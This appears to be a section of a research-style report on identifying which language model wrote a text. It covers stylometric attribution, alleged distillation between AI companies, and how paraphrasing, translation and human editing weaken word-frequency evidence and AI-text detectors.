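But a new model can still be easy to attribute. Gemini 4 Argon came out in October, and Fable 5.2 attributed all 75 of its texts to Google. The judges also found far more of Claude's traits, such as dry wit and dashes with spaces around them, in Kimi K3's texts than in Kimi K2's. A judge might list such traits to justify an answer it has already chosen. Delta avoids this problem because it is calculated from word counts, and it also puts Kimi K3 closest to Claude.

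The second alternative is that recent models from many companies write in the same dense style, which packs more information into fewer words. Kimi K3 would then resemble Claude because both are recent. Desai and colleagues measured density in six ways, including strings of three or more nouns, the distance between grammatically linked words, and word pairs that do not occur in a reference sample. They used regression to predict each of the 166 features from these six measures, subtracted the predictions, and recalculated Delta from what was left.

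In all three kinds of writing, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax releases were still closest to a GPT model. The shifts towards GPT stayed the same size, while those towards Claude shrank to a median of 60% of their original size (71% for GLM-5.3 and 48% for Kimi K3). A shared dense style could therefore account for about half of Kimi K3's shift towards Claude, but for none of the shifts towards GPT.

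Even this may understate the effect of shared style. The six measures predicted only 6% to 8% of the variation in the average feature. Density may have little influence on common words, or the measures may capture it badly and leave some of its effect in the adjusted distances. Recent models could also share other habits unrelated to density.

On balance, distillation explains the pattern better than unfamiliarity or density alone, particularly because Kimi K3 moved toward Claude's style while MiniMax M3 moved toward GPT's. A general trend among recent models would not easily produce that difference.

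### Why resemblance does not prove copying

A company that finds its own style in a competitor's model still has to show how the style got there. The competitor may have secretly queried the company's model, used a public collection of dialogues, such as the ChatGPT dialogues in Sun and colleagues' experiment, or trained on the web. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31.1% of the good-quality web text from August 2026. A model trained on such text could pick up much of Claude's or GPT's style without its developer ever querying either. Web text is a less convincing explanation for a sudden change, such as the one between Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, but a new collection of fine-tuning examples from any source could cause one.

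Resemblance between two models' text also doesn't show which model influenced the other, or whether either did. When ChatGPT was left off the list of candidates, Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Phi-4. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-4o, came out months before Phi-4 and can't have learned from it. Phi-4's developers used a lot of AI-generated training data, so any influence probably ran from GPT-4o to Phi-4, or both models resemble some common source.

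Distillation may also leave no obvious trace in a model's prose. According to Desai and colleagues, Anthropic alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the Qwen3.6 27B texts to Alibaba. If the allegation is true, Alibaba may have copied skills such as coding, which need not change how a model writes an opinion piece.

### The allegations and the replies

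Companies and governments have made distillation accusations on other grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that competitors broke its terms of service and regional restrictions to distill Claude.

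Account records of this kind are evidence about whether someone collected the outputs, which word counts can't show. They don't by themselves establish what the collector trained on them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers disputed the claims about the model in July, citing a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited its technical innovations. More detailed accusations followed. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector overall. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*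 (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, amid growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

Some of the accusations name specific models, so we can compare them with the stylistic evidence. The US advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot ran a campaign between May and July, and that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the two models that the judges attributed almost entirely to Claude. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, which is probably too little time to train a large model from scratch but enough for a late round of fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found that examples used at that stage could largely override a model's earlier habits.

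The match is less impressive for Alibaba and MiniMax, because the advisory alleges that both companies distilled Claude and GPT-5. The stylistic results would have seemed to fit whether their new models had moved towards Claude or GPT. Elon Musk admitted in testimony in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The judges attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, but that model was released five months after the testimony, which may not apply to it.

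### Tracing ancestry from the model itself

An investigator with access to the model itself, not only its text, can often establish where its weights came from. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a fingerprint from a model's internal activity when it refuses a request. This method matched all 76 modified models in the test to the correct family among six original families, including models that developers had compressed or merged with others. Models with separate training histories had fingerprints with almost no similarity. *One Sequence Is Enough* describes other methods, which compare models' internal activity on the same inputs or send specially designed queries to a suspected copy.

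Fingerprints of a model's weights could settle whether a supposedly new model is a modified Llama or Qwen. They are less suited to detecting distillation, because the student learns from the teacher's text and never receives its weights. If someone fine-tuned Qwen on Claude's responses, a weight fingerprint would presumably still identify Qwen, while the word frequencies might point to Claude.

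## Text paraphrased or translated by another model

A passage can carry the habits of two models even if neither trained on the other's text. Suppose someone asks Claude for an article, asks GPT to paraphrase it, and sends the result to an editor. The editor can count only the words in the final version. Attribution by word counts assumes that nobody has altered the text since the model generated it, which is false here.

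### How rewording changes the counts

Claude might have written, "The results of the study show that the use of the drug leads to a reduction in the risk of stroke." Five of the 21 words in that sentence are "the" and three are "of".

The smallest change is to replace content words with synonyms. If "results" becomes "findings" and "reduction" becomes "drop", the sentence still uses "the" five times and "of" three times, so its function-word profile would not change.

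Restructuring the sentence has a much bigger effect: "Patients who took the drug were less likely to have a stroke, the study found." The meaning is nearly the same, but "the" now makes up two of the 15 words, down from 24% to 13%, and "of" is gone. Phrases such as "the use of" and "the risk of" express actions and events as nouns, which usually need "the" and "of" to connect them in English. A rewriter that uses verbs instead will lower the rates of both words throughout a passage. Human writers find it hard to control their function words, but a model changes them as a side effect of restructuring sentences.

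The rewriter also adds its own habits. It may start a sentence with "Notably", use a contraction or split a long sentence in two. Claude's word choices remain where GPT copies the original, but GPT's own probabilities have more influence where it rephrases.

A rough way to describe the result is to treat each word's new rate as a weighted average:

$$r_{\text{final}} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{writer}} + w\,r_{\text{rewriter}}$$

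Here w is the rewriter's share of the influence. If the writer uses "also" 4 times per thousand words, the rewriter uses it 8 times, and w is 0.8, the final rate is 7.2. In real rewriting, w would differ from word to word and from request to request.

### Similar curves, different words

Suppose that a 500-word passage has these counts before and after a paraphrase of the same length:

| Word | Before | After |
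|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 29 |
| of | 18 | 10 |
| and | 14 | 18 |
| to | 12 | 14 |
| in | 9 | 12 |
| that | 7 | 7 |

The sorted counts are 30, 18, 14, 12, 9 and 7 before the paraphrase and 29, 18, 14, 12, 10 and 7 after it. The differences add up to 2 occurrences when the counts are compared by rank and 18 when they are compared by word. The two curves would be almost impossible to tell apart, but a word-frequency profile would show that the count for "of" fell by nearly half.

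Curves sometimes stay this stable, but not always. In the retrieval study described earlier, three models rewrote human-written documents, and the exponent for common words barely changed for scientific papers but fell for forum answers.

If the writer and the rewriter have similar curves, finding the same q and s before and after a paraphrase doesn't show that the original attribution still holds. The unchanged curve fits both equally well, while the words that could distinguish them may already match the rewriter's usage.

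### Sun and colleagues' rewriting tests

Sun and colleagues tested how much evidence of the source remains after rewriting. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the responses of their five chat models, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph. For each kind of rewriting, they trained a classifier on the rewritten responses, labelled with the model that had written the original. They did the same for four small instruction-trained models and the four corresponding base models.

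| Version of the text | Chat models | Instruction-trained models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| (Guessing) | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Paraphrasing made errors about four times as common for the chat models, but the classifier still identified the right model more than nine times in ten. The translation result is more surprising because Chinese has no articles. Text translated into Chinese doesn't keep the English frequencies of "the" and "of", so the classifier must have used other features.

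Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact wording in predicting the source. In a separate comparison, they had a language model describe how responses differed, and it described ChatGPT's as detailed and explanatory and Claude's as shorter and more direct. Such differences would remain in a Chinese translation.

The translated responses may also have kept their layout and relative length, because the translation request did not mention either. Formatting alone had identified the chat models 73.1% of the time. Translation reduced attribution accuracy more for the base models, which write mostly plain text, than for the instruction-trained models, as we would expect if layout provided some of the surviving evidence.

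Summarizing a response in one paragraph removes most of its layout and evens out the lengths. The 58.1% accuracy on summaries is therefore probably closer to what is achievable from the choice of content alone, though a summary also discards much of the content. That accuracy is still nearly three times chance.

### Why retraining makes the task easier

GPT-4o mini had rewritten both the training text and the test text for these classifiers, with the same request. Its habits appeared in every example, so they could not help separate the candidates, and the classifiers could learn to ignore them. An editor who doesn't know that a passage was paraphrased would compare it with unaltered samples.

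The weighted average shows the difference. Suppose that model A uses "also" 4 times per thousand words, model B uses it once, and a rewriter with a rate of 8 has 80% of the influence:

| | Original rate | Rate after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 6.6 |

An editor who has only the original rates would attribute both rewritten texts to A, since 7.2 and 6.6 are each closer to 4 than to 1. If the rewriter were also a candidate, the editor would attribute both to the rewriter. A retrained classifier can put the boundary at 6.9 and still tell the two texts apart.

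It needs about 70 times as much text to do so. The gap between the models has shrunk from 3 to 0.6, which alone calls for 25 times as much text for the same reliability. The word is also more frequent now, so its count varies more by chance. A classifier that combines many features would lose less, as the 91.4% shows.

Retraining cannot recover evidence that the rewriter has destroyed. Let K(y|x) be the probability that the rewriter turns text x into text y, and assume that this depends only on the text and not on which model wrote it. The total variation distance between the two sources after rewriting is then

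$$D' = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y\left|\sum_x K(y\mid x)\,\bigl(P_A(x)-P_B(x)\bigr)\right| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_x\left|P_A(x)-P_B(x)\right| = D$$

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities K(y|x) add up to 1 over all results y. The best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, so even an ideal judge who knows exactly how the rewriter behaves cannot do better on rewritten text than on the originals.

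An editor who suspects that a particular model rewrote a passage could follow Sun and colleagues' approach and have that model paraphrase samples from every candidate. If the rewriter is unknown, the number of profiles to compare grows quickly. Five models require five profiles for unrewritten text and 25 for text rewritten once, one for each pairing of writer and rewriter, for a total of 30. A different request to the rewriter might require another set.

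### Classifiers that had not seen rewritten text

The harder test is to train a classifier on unaltered text and then give it paraphrases. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) ran this test on text from seven sources: human writers and six language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. The models had continued the same openings of news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit posts, reviews and other texts. The researchers used half of the text for training. Four programs paraphrased the other half in three rounds, with each round rewriting the output of the one before.

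These are the average F1 scores of the best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT language model, with the original source counted as the right answer. Random guessing among the seven sources would score about 0.14.

| Paraphraser | Original text | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
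| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the loss came in the first round. The weighted average would predict this, because a rewriter with 80% of the influence removes 80% of the writer's distinctive rates in the first round and another 16% in the second. Pegasus did the least damage. It paraphrases one sentence at a time, so it cannot reorganise a paragraph.

A classifier based on stylometric measures, the closest to the editor's method, scored 0.71 on the original text and 0.32 after ChatGPT paraphrased it once. A classifier that gave extra weight to distinctive words had the lowest score on the original text, 0.61, but fell only to 0.35, slightly above BERT. Paraphrasing changed style far more than content, so evidence from the subject matter may have survived a little better. Informal writing, such as reviews and Reddit posts, changed more than news and scientific abstracts.

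When BERT misclassified text paraphrased by ChatGPT or PaLM 2, it mostly labeled the paraphrasing model as the source. Its errors on text paraphrased by Dipper or Pegasus were spread more evenly over the candidate sources, which included neither program.

Tripto and colleagues then scored the same task counting the paraphraser as the correct author. On ChatGPT's paraphrases, BERT's score was 6.9% lower than on the original text, compared with 57.1% lower when the original source counted as correct. A consistent match to one model could therefore mean that the model wrote the passage or only paraphrased it.

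All of these models are obsolete, and ChatGPT was asked only to paraphrase at a similar length. A current model might preserve more of the original style, especially if the user asked it to, so the exact scores are a poor guide to results in 2026. But a rewriting model still has to choose words, and its own habits will influence those choices.

### Plot and structure after rewording

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording more than what happens in it. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tried to use this to recognise AI fiction. They collected 10,272 human short stories and had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from prompts based on them. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. A language model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices bring about the ending. A classifier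 then received these answers instead of the story's text.

A classifier using only the 257 questions about narrative separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. Russell and colleagues then had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overwritten prose and other typical faults. On these stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Replacing clichés leaves narrative features such as flashbacks and subplots unchanged.

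That was a detection test. The paper reports attribution results only for unedited stories, where classifiers based on the narrative questions identified the right one of six sources 68.4% of the time. Classifiers that used the words did so at least 99.5% of the time. The narrative features seem the most durable, but they are much weaker evidence of which model wrote a story. GPT, for example, used gossip to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Finding gossip in a story makes GPT only 1.2 to 1.5 times as probable as any one alternative. An analyst would need many such clues, and a 500-word passage may contain very little plot.

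*SlopShape* (2026) repeats the approach on company blog posts with the same five models. It compares 2,250 human posts written before ChatGPT's release with 11,250 AI posts on the same subjects, using features that describe how a post presents its argument. The AI posts more often announced their thesis before the first section, contrasted a modern method with an outdated one, and restated the thesis at the end. The paper's author runs a company that sells a product for visibility in AI search.

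Each model then reworded its own posts in the test set, 1,450 in all, while keeping the claims, facts and links. The classifier received no training on the reworded posts. These are its F1 scores for telling human from AI writing:

| Features | Original posts | Reworded posts |
|---|---|---|
| 176 features of structure | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 27 features of style | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Both | 98.0% | 97.3% |

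Structure survived well, but style did almost as well, so the test gives little support to the idea that structure is more durable. The style features were also a language model's answers to questions, such as how complex the sentences are, rather than word counts. The comparison left out the classifiers that used wording directly, which scored between 99.3% and 100% on the original posts.

The rewording may also have been lighter than it sounds. On average, 73% of the 13-word sequences in a post no longer appeared word for word, but changing one word can break 13 overlapping sequences. If a rewriter changes each word independently with probability c, the share of sequences that survive is (1 − c)¹³, which is 27% when c is just under 0.10. Changing about one word in ten could therefore have produced the 73% figure, although the true share of changed words is probably higher because edits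 tend to cluster.

Claude kept 54% of its 13-word sequences and Gemini only 0.3%, but their detection scores were almost the same, at 95.3% and 95.9%. This is better evidence that the structural features can withstand heavy rewording.

Identifying which model wrote a post was much harder than detecting AI text. On the original posts, the structural features identified the right source 68.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. One of the six sources was human and easy to recognise, so accuracy on the AI posts alone must have been about 63%. Claude had the lowest F1 score, at 0.54, although it had been the easiest of the five models to recognise in Russell and colleagues' fiction, with 0.77 on narrative features. Both studies used the same version of Claude, so how recognisable a model is depends partly on what it is writing.

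*SlopShape* reports no accuracy for naming the model after rewording. Good detection scores don't show that a classifier could still do this, because telling five models apart depends on smaller differences than telling them all from people. Rewording could make Claude's posts look like Kimi's while leaving them recognisably AI-generated. In both studies, models also reworked only their own text, with Gemini editing its own stories and each of the five models rewording its own posts. Finding out whether a classifier names the writer or the rewriter would require a test in which one model rewords another's posts, such as GPT rewording Claude's.

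### The first model or the last

Tripto and colleagues ask whether a text still has the same author after several rounds of paraphrase. They compare this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. For example, if Claude wrote an article and GPT has since replaced nearly all its sentences, it is unclear which model is the author.

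Researchers have made different assumptions about whether a paraphrased text should be attributed to its original source or to the model that rewrote it, often without discussing the choice. Some use paraphrase to test detectors and count it as an error when the detector no longer identifies the original source. Others have a model rewrite human documents and label the results AI-generated.

The argument for naming the first model as the author is that it supplied the ideas. Tripto and colleagues connect this view with the distinction in copyright law between an idea and its expression, and argue that authorship should stay with the original source where content matters most, as in disputes over plagiarism in scientific papers. Copyright law protects the expression and not the idea, however, so the comparison does not settle who owns a paraphrase. Naming the first model also suits an investigator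 who wants to know which model first produced false or dangerous information, since rewording does not change where the information came from.

The argument for attributing a text to the last model that rewrote it is that this model produced the wording. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, the new planks are identical to the old ones, but a paraphraser replaces words with different ones, in proportions typical of that model. Tripto and colleagues conclude that substantial paraphrasing should change authorship where style or word probabilities matter most, as in AI detection. Burrows's Delta measures this kind of evidence. If it matches a heavily paraphrased passage to GPT, it identifies the model whose wording the passage most resembles, even if Claude planned every paragraph.

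They also describe a third answer, that the two models share authorship. This is often the most useful answer for an investigator seeking records, because Claude's provider may have the original request and GPT's provider may have the final wording. An investigator who names only one model could miss the other provider's records. It is still unsettled how much rewording changes authorship. Tripto and colleagues propose developing a measure with a threshold for this, but any threshold would depend on whether the dispute is about the ideas or the wording.

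## Text written partly by people and partly by models

The editor's passage may have a human co-author. Someone might ask Claude for a draft and rework it, or write a draft and ask Claude to polish it. They might paste two paragraphs by Claude between their own. They might also use several models, with Claude writing the article, GPT shortening it and Gemini adding an introduction. In these cases, a method that names a single source can identify only one of the contributors.

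The share of text that comes from a model varies a lot in practice. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) compared an AI system's draft answers on a business form with the version that a professional submitted. About a fifth of the professional's text came from the draft. The median answer kept 1.2% of the drafted wording, but 9 of the 44 answers kept between 20% and 50%. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), volunteers writing audio descriptions kept on average 93% of the better AI drafts and 67% of the weaker ones.

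### What mixing does to a word-frequency profile

The arithmetic is simplest when someone joins passages from two sources without changing them. Suppose that source A contributes n_A words, of which c_A are "the", and source B contributes n_B words, of which c_B are "the". The frequency of "the" in the joined text is

$$p = \frac{c_A + c_B}{n_A + n_B} = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,p_B, \qquad w = \frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}$$

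A word's frequency in a mixed text is the average of its frequencies in each source's writing, weighted by each source's share of the words, as *Rank-frequency relation for Chinese characters* (2013) notes. If Claude wrote 300 words with "the" at 4% and a person wrote 200 words with "the" at 7%, the combined text has "the" at 5.2%.

The standardised scores that Burrows's Delta uses average in the same way. Both sources have the same μ and σ for each word, and μ = wμ + (1 − w)μ, so

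$$z = \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma} = w\,z_A + (1-w)\,z_B$$

Suppose A wrote a share w of a text's words and B wrote the rest. Ignoring sampling error, the text's word-frequency z-scores are z = w z_A + (1 − w) z_B, so z − z_A = (1 − w)(z_B − z_A). The text's Delta from A is therefore (1 − w) times the Delta between A and B, and its Delta from B is w times that distance. If A and B are the only candidates, Delta attributes the text to whichever wrote more of the words.

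Editing by a person, like rewording by a model, follows this formula only loosely. For example, an editor might delete every dash and "delve" but leave every "of".

### How a mixture can point to an innocent third party

A longer list of candidates can produce a worse mistake. Suppose that A uses "the" more than average and "of" less, B does the reverse, and C is close to average on both. Someone joins equal amounts of text by A and B, and the opposite habits cancel out:

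| Source | Score for "the" | Score for "of" | Delta from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0 | 0 | |

The mixture is 20 times closer to C, which wrote none of it, than to either real source. With these scores, C is the closest match whenever A's share is between about 24% and 74%.

More text would not help, because a longer mixture in the same proportions would only settle closer to (0, 0). Checking whether repeated random samples of words all lead to the same name, as Eder does, would not expose the mistake either, because the samples would consistently point to C.

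A third candidate can easily fall between two others when the profile has only two words. With 150 words, C would have to lie roughly between A and B on most of them, which is less likely. Candidates with average habits are most at risk. An analyst could add mixtures to the candidates, but the equal mixture would fit this text only 0.05 better than C does, which is far less than the sampling error in a 500-word passage.

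### Why sorted curves do not average

Joining two texts doesn't simply average their rank-frequency curves. In the earlier example, one ten-word text uses "the", "and" and "of" 5, 3 and 2 times, and the other uses them 2, 3 and 5 times. Their sorted curves are identical, so the average would be the same curve. But the joined text has counts of 7, 6 and 7, which sort to 7, 7 and 6. The top word's share falls from 50% to 35%, and the curve is flatter than either original.

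This happens because the word at a given rank can differ from text to text. Let T_k be the share of a text that its k most common words account for. The joined text's k most common words cannot make up more of A's part than A's own k most common words do, and the same is true of B, so

$$T_k(\text{joined}) \le w\,T_k(A) + (1-w)\,T_k(B)$$

The size of the gap depends on which words the two sources share, and the curves don't show which words those are. The fitted q and s of a combined text therefore don't have to lie between those of its sources.

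In *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions*, Williams, Bagrow and colleagues (2014) argue that overlap between the vocabularies of different texts causes the bend in the rank-frequency curves of large collections, after which the frequencies of rarer words fall faster. They illustrate the overlap with two 12-word excerpts from *A Tale of Two Cities*. Each has seven different words, but together they have only ten, because "it", "was", "the" and "of" occur in both. In nearly 20,000 English books, the bend came at about rank 5,850, close to the average of 5,900 different words per book. The match was much looser in some other languages, such as French.

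A good fit to Zipf's law does not show that a text has a single author. *Rank-frequency relation for Chinese characters* found that the law fitted English texts better after they were joined.

### When a model polishes a person's draft

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, which averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. One prompt asked the model to improve the story, another only to rewrite it, and a third to improve it while preserving the author's voice.

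When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the study's 13 style markers in the same direction. On average, the proportion of function words fell by 8%, first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%, while a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. Function words, which stylometrists trust most, were among the markers this protected least, and their decline shrank by only about 10% to 15%.

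Van Nuenen then tested whether the rewrites still resembled their originals. For each rewrite, the test found the closest of the 300 original texts, using either character patterns and word length or Burrows's Delta. This is how often the closest text was the right one after the request to improve the story:

| Rewriting model | Character patterns and word length | Burrows's Delta |
|---|---|---|
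| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| (Guessing) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

GPT-5.4 preserved the most, probably because it changed the texts least. Even so, the character-based test failed to trace over 85% of its rewrites to their originals.

These figures measure how much of the human author's signal was lost, not how accurately the model could be identified. A text rewritten by Claude can lose its author's habits without gaining enough of Claude's to identify Claude. Because the models changed the texts in the same direction, polished texts by different models may even be harder to tell apart. Some differences remained. GPT-5.4 and Gemini cut four or five sentences per text on average, while Claude added nine. The study did not test whether a classifier could use these differences to identify the model.

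The test was also hard because it used one short text per person and ignored content, even though the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning. It did not measure how well two unedited texts by the same person would match.

Methods that can use content do better at recognising the human author. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite human texts to hide the author's style. Of 34 stories by writers Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, Opus named the author of 32 before the rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. For private peer reviews, whose authors are mostly less famous, its accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%.

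### When a person edits a model's draft

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The participants also wrote other texts of this kind without help. A neural model trained to recognise authors then measured how similar the styles were.

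Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style by about half a standard deviation. But the edited drafts were still much closer to AI writing than to the same person's unassisted writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to that person's unassisted writing. Participants did not seem to notice this, and rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as what they had written alone.

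The study shows that traces of AI style can survive human editing. Because all the drafts came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, it does not show whether those traces would identify the provider as OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

The participants' edits included removing dashes, adding contractions and changing "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". Such edits leave most uses of "the" and "of" in place. A profile of common words might therefore change less under light human editing than under a rewrite by another model, but Baumler and colleagues did not measure this.

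*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes results from *Beemo* (2024), a collection of AI-generated texts that experts edited. The experts' edits made the texts harder to detect as AI-generated, while edits by another model did not make them pass as human-written.

### Naming the model after human editing

No published experiment seems to measure how often a method names the right model after a person has edited the model's text. Desai and colleagues tested attribution to a company only on texts generated entirely by AI. A few other studies come close to measuring this.

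*FAID* (Ta, Van and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for 83,350 English and Vietnamese texts, mostly academic, written by people, models or both. The classifier learns to place texts from the same model family near one another, then compares a new text with its nearest neighbours. It chose correctly among GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and human authorship 79.6% of the time.

In the jointly written texts, a model had polished, paraphrased or continued human writing, and no person had edited the model's words afterwards. Ta and colleagues separately tested 400 samples that people had revised, and report 84.8% accuracy at classifying texts as human, AI-generated or collaborative, not at naming the model family. They also warn that attribution to one family may fail when someone uses different models for drafting, rewriting and polishing.

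*DETree* (2025) tested texts that had passed through several authors in turn. It reports how well a classifier separates two known histories, using a score (AUC) that is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for chance:

| What differs between the two histories | What happened afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o or a person wrote the draft | Gemma polished it | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o or a person wrote the draft | GPT-3.5 rewrote it and Gemma polished it | 97.0% |
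| GPT-3.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote GPT-4o's draft | Gemma polished it | 76.5% |

The model in the middle was the hardest to identify, even with only two possibilities.

Good detection scores on edited text do not show that a method can identify which model generated it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), having a model rewrite texts in a different style cut accuracy at naming the original generator from 98.7% to 29.0%, although the texts could still be distinguished from human writing.

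### Datasets with graded amounts of editing

Some newer datasets vary how much of a text a model has edited. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpAI-Bench, which starts from 15,722 human documents. A model edits each document in eight steps, raising the share of edited sentences from 0% to 15%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The type of edit also varies, from polishing and paraphrasing to compressing and expanding.

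More editing did not always make the AI's involvement easier to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score for identifying the edited sentences in student essays rose to 65.5% with 40% of the sentences edited, fell to 52.7% at 50%, the compression step, and recovered to 81.5% at 75%. The even split between human and AI sentences cannot fully explain the drop, because in separate tests that kept the type of edit constant, scores did not generally drop sharply at 50%. Compression was also usually harder to detect than expansion in those tests.

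Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, flagged 48.5% of news articles in which a model had edited 15% of the sentences, but its false alarm rate on unedited articles was almost as high, at 47.7%. It flagged only 23.9% of articles in which a model had edited every sentence.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier recognised 89% of AI-generated texts but only 63% of AI-edited ones. It labelled 32% of the edited texts as human-written and about 6% as AI-generated.

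All of these are tests of detection. OpAI-Bench includes edits by several models, so researchers could also use it to test whether a classifier can identify the model at each level of editing. That test would not cover people editing a model's draft, because a person wrote the first version of every document.

### When edited text counts as AI text

Datasets and detectors often label edited text differently because they use different definitions of AI text. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In OpAI-Bench's lightest version, the edits change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only if the changes exceed a threshold. A lightly polished essay can therefore be AI prose by Desai and colleagues' definition and human writing by Pangram's.

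Even labels for individual words can overstate how much of a text a model wrote. If a model changes one word in a 20-word sentence, OpAI-Bench labels all 20 words as AI. *HACo-Det* (2025) takes account of which words the model changed when it labels them. *MixDetect* (2026) gives each word a score instead of a yes-or-no label. It multiplies the estimated probability that AI edited the word by the estimated strength of the edit, so a word with a 90% chance of a slight edit, of strength 0.2, would score 0.18.

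Other datasets define the categories by the instructions given to the model. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) asks models for minimal sentence-by-sentence edits in one category and freer rewriting in another. For its fully AI category, the model receives only a short opening by a person and writes the rest. If a model makes larger edits than requested in the minimal-edit category, the text could still be labeled "low-AI".

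Commercial detectors also differ in which texts they classify as AI-generated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 80.1% of texts that AI had refined, while GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Moving the cut-off score from 0.4 to 0.6 changed these figures by only a few percentage points, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero gave the same label as Pangram to 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but to only 392 of 500 that Pangram had labelled AI.

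A passage can meet either definition of AI-edited text without containing any evidence of which model edited it. Suppose a model changes 2% of a 500-word passage, which is ten words. Someone who saw the edit could truthfully call the passage AI-edited, but its word counts would give almost no evidence of whether Claude or GPT had edited it.

### Analysing a text window by window

If a person and a model wrote separate parts of a text, an analyst could divide it into windows and attribute each one. A window that falls entirely within one part has a single source, so it avoids the problem of the innocent third party. This could work well for a long report with one AI-written chapter.

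Windows are much less useful for short passages, because fewer words mean more sampling error. In the earlier example of joined text, "the" makes up 4% of Claude's words and 7% of the person's, so the expected counts in a 100-word window are 4 and 7. An analyst who attributed windows with five or fewer uses to Claude and the rest to the person would be wrong about a quarter of the time. With 500-word windows and a cut-off halfway between the expected counts, the error rate would fall to about 7%, but the editor's whole passage is only 500 words long.

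Using many windows also raises the chance of a false match. If each of five independent windows has a 5% chance of being wrongly matched to a particular model, the chance of at least one false match is about 23%. Overlapping windows make it easier to find where the source changes, but they add little independent evidence because they reuse the same words.

Detectors can use shorter windows than Delta because they learn from more than word frequencies. Pangram, for example, scores a text in segments before giving an overall label. But locating AI text within a document is still difficult. On OpAI-Bench news articles with 60% of sentences edited by AI, two methods for marking the edited words or passages had F1 scores of only 13% and 12% without extra training.

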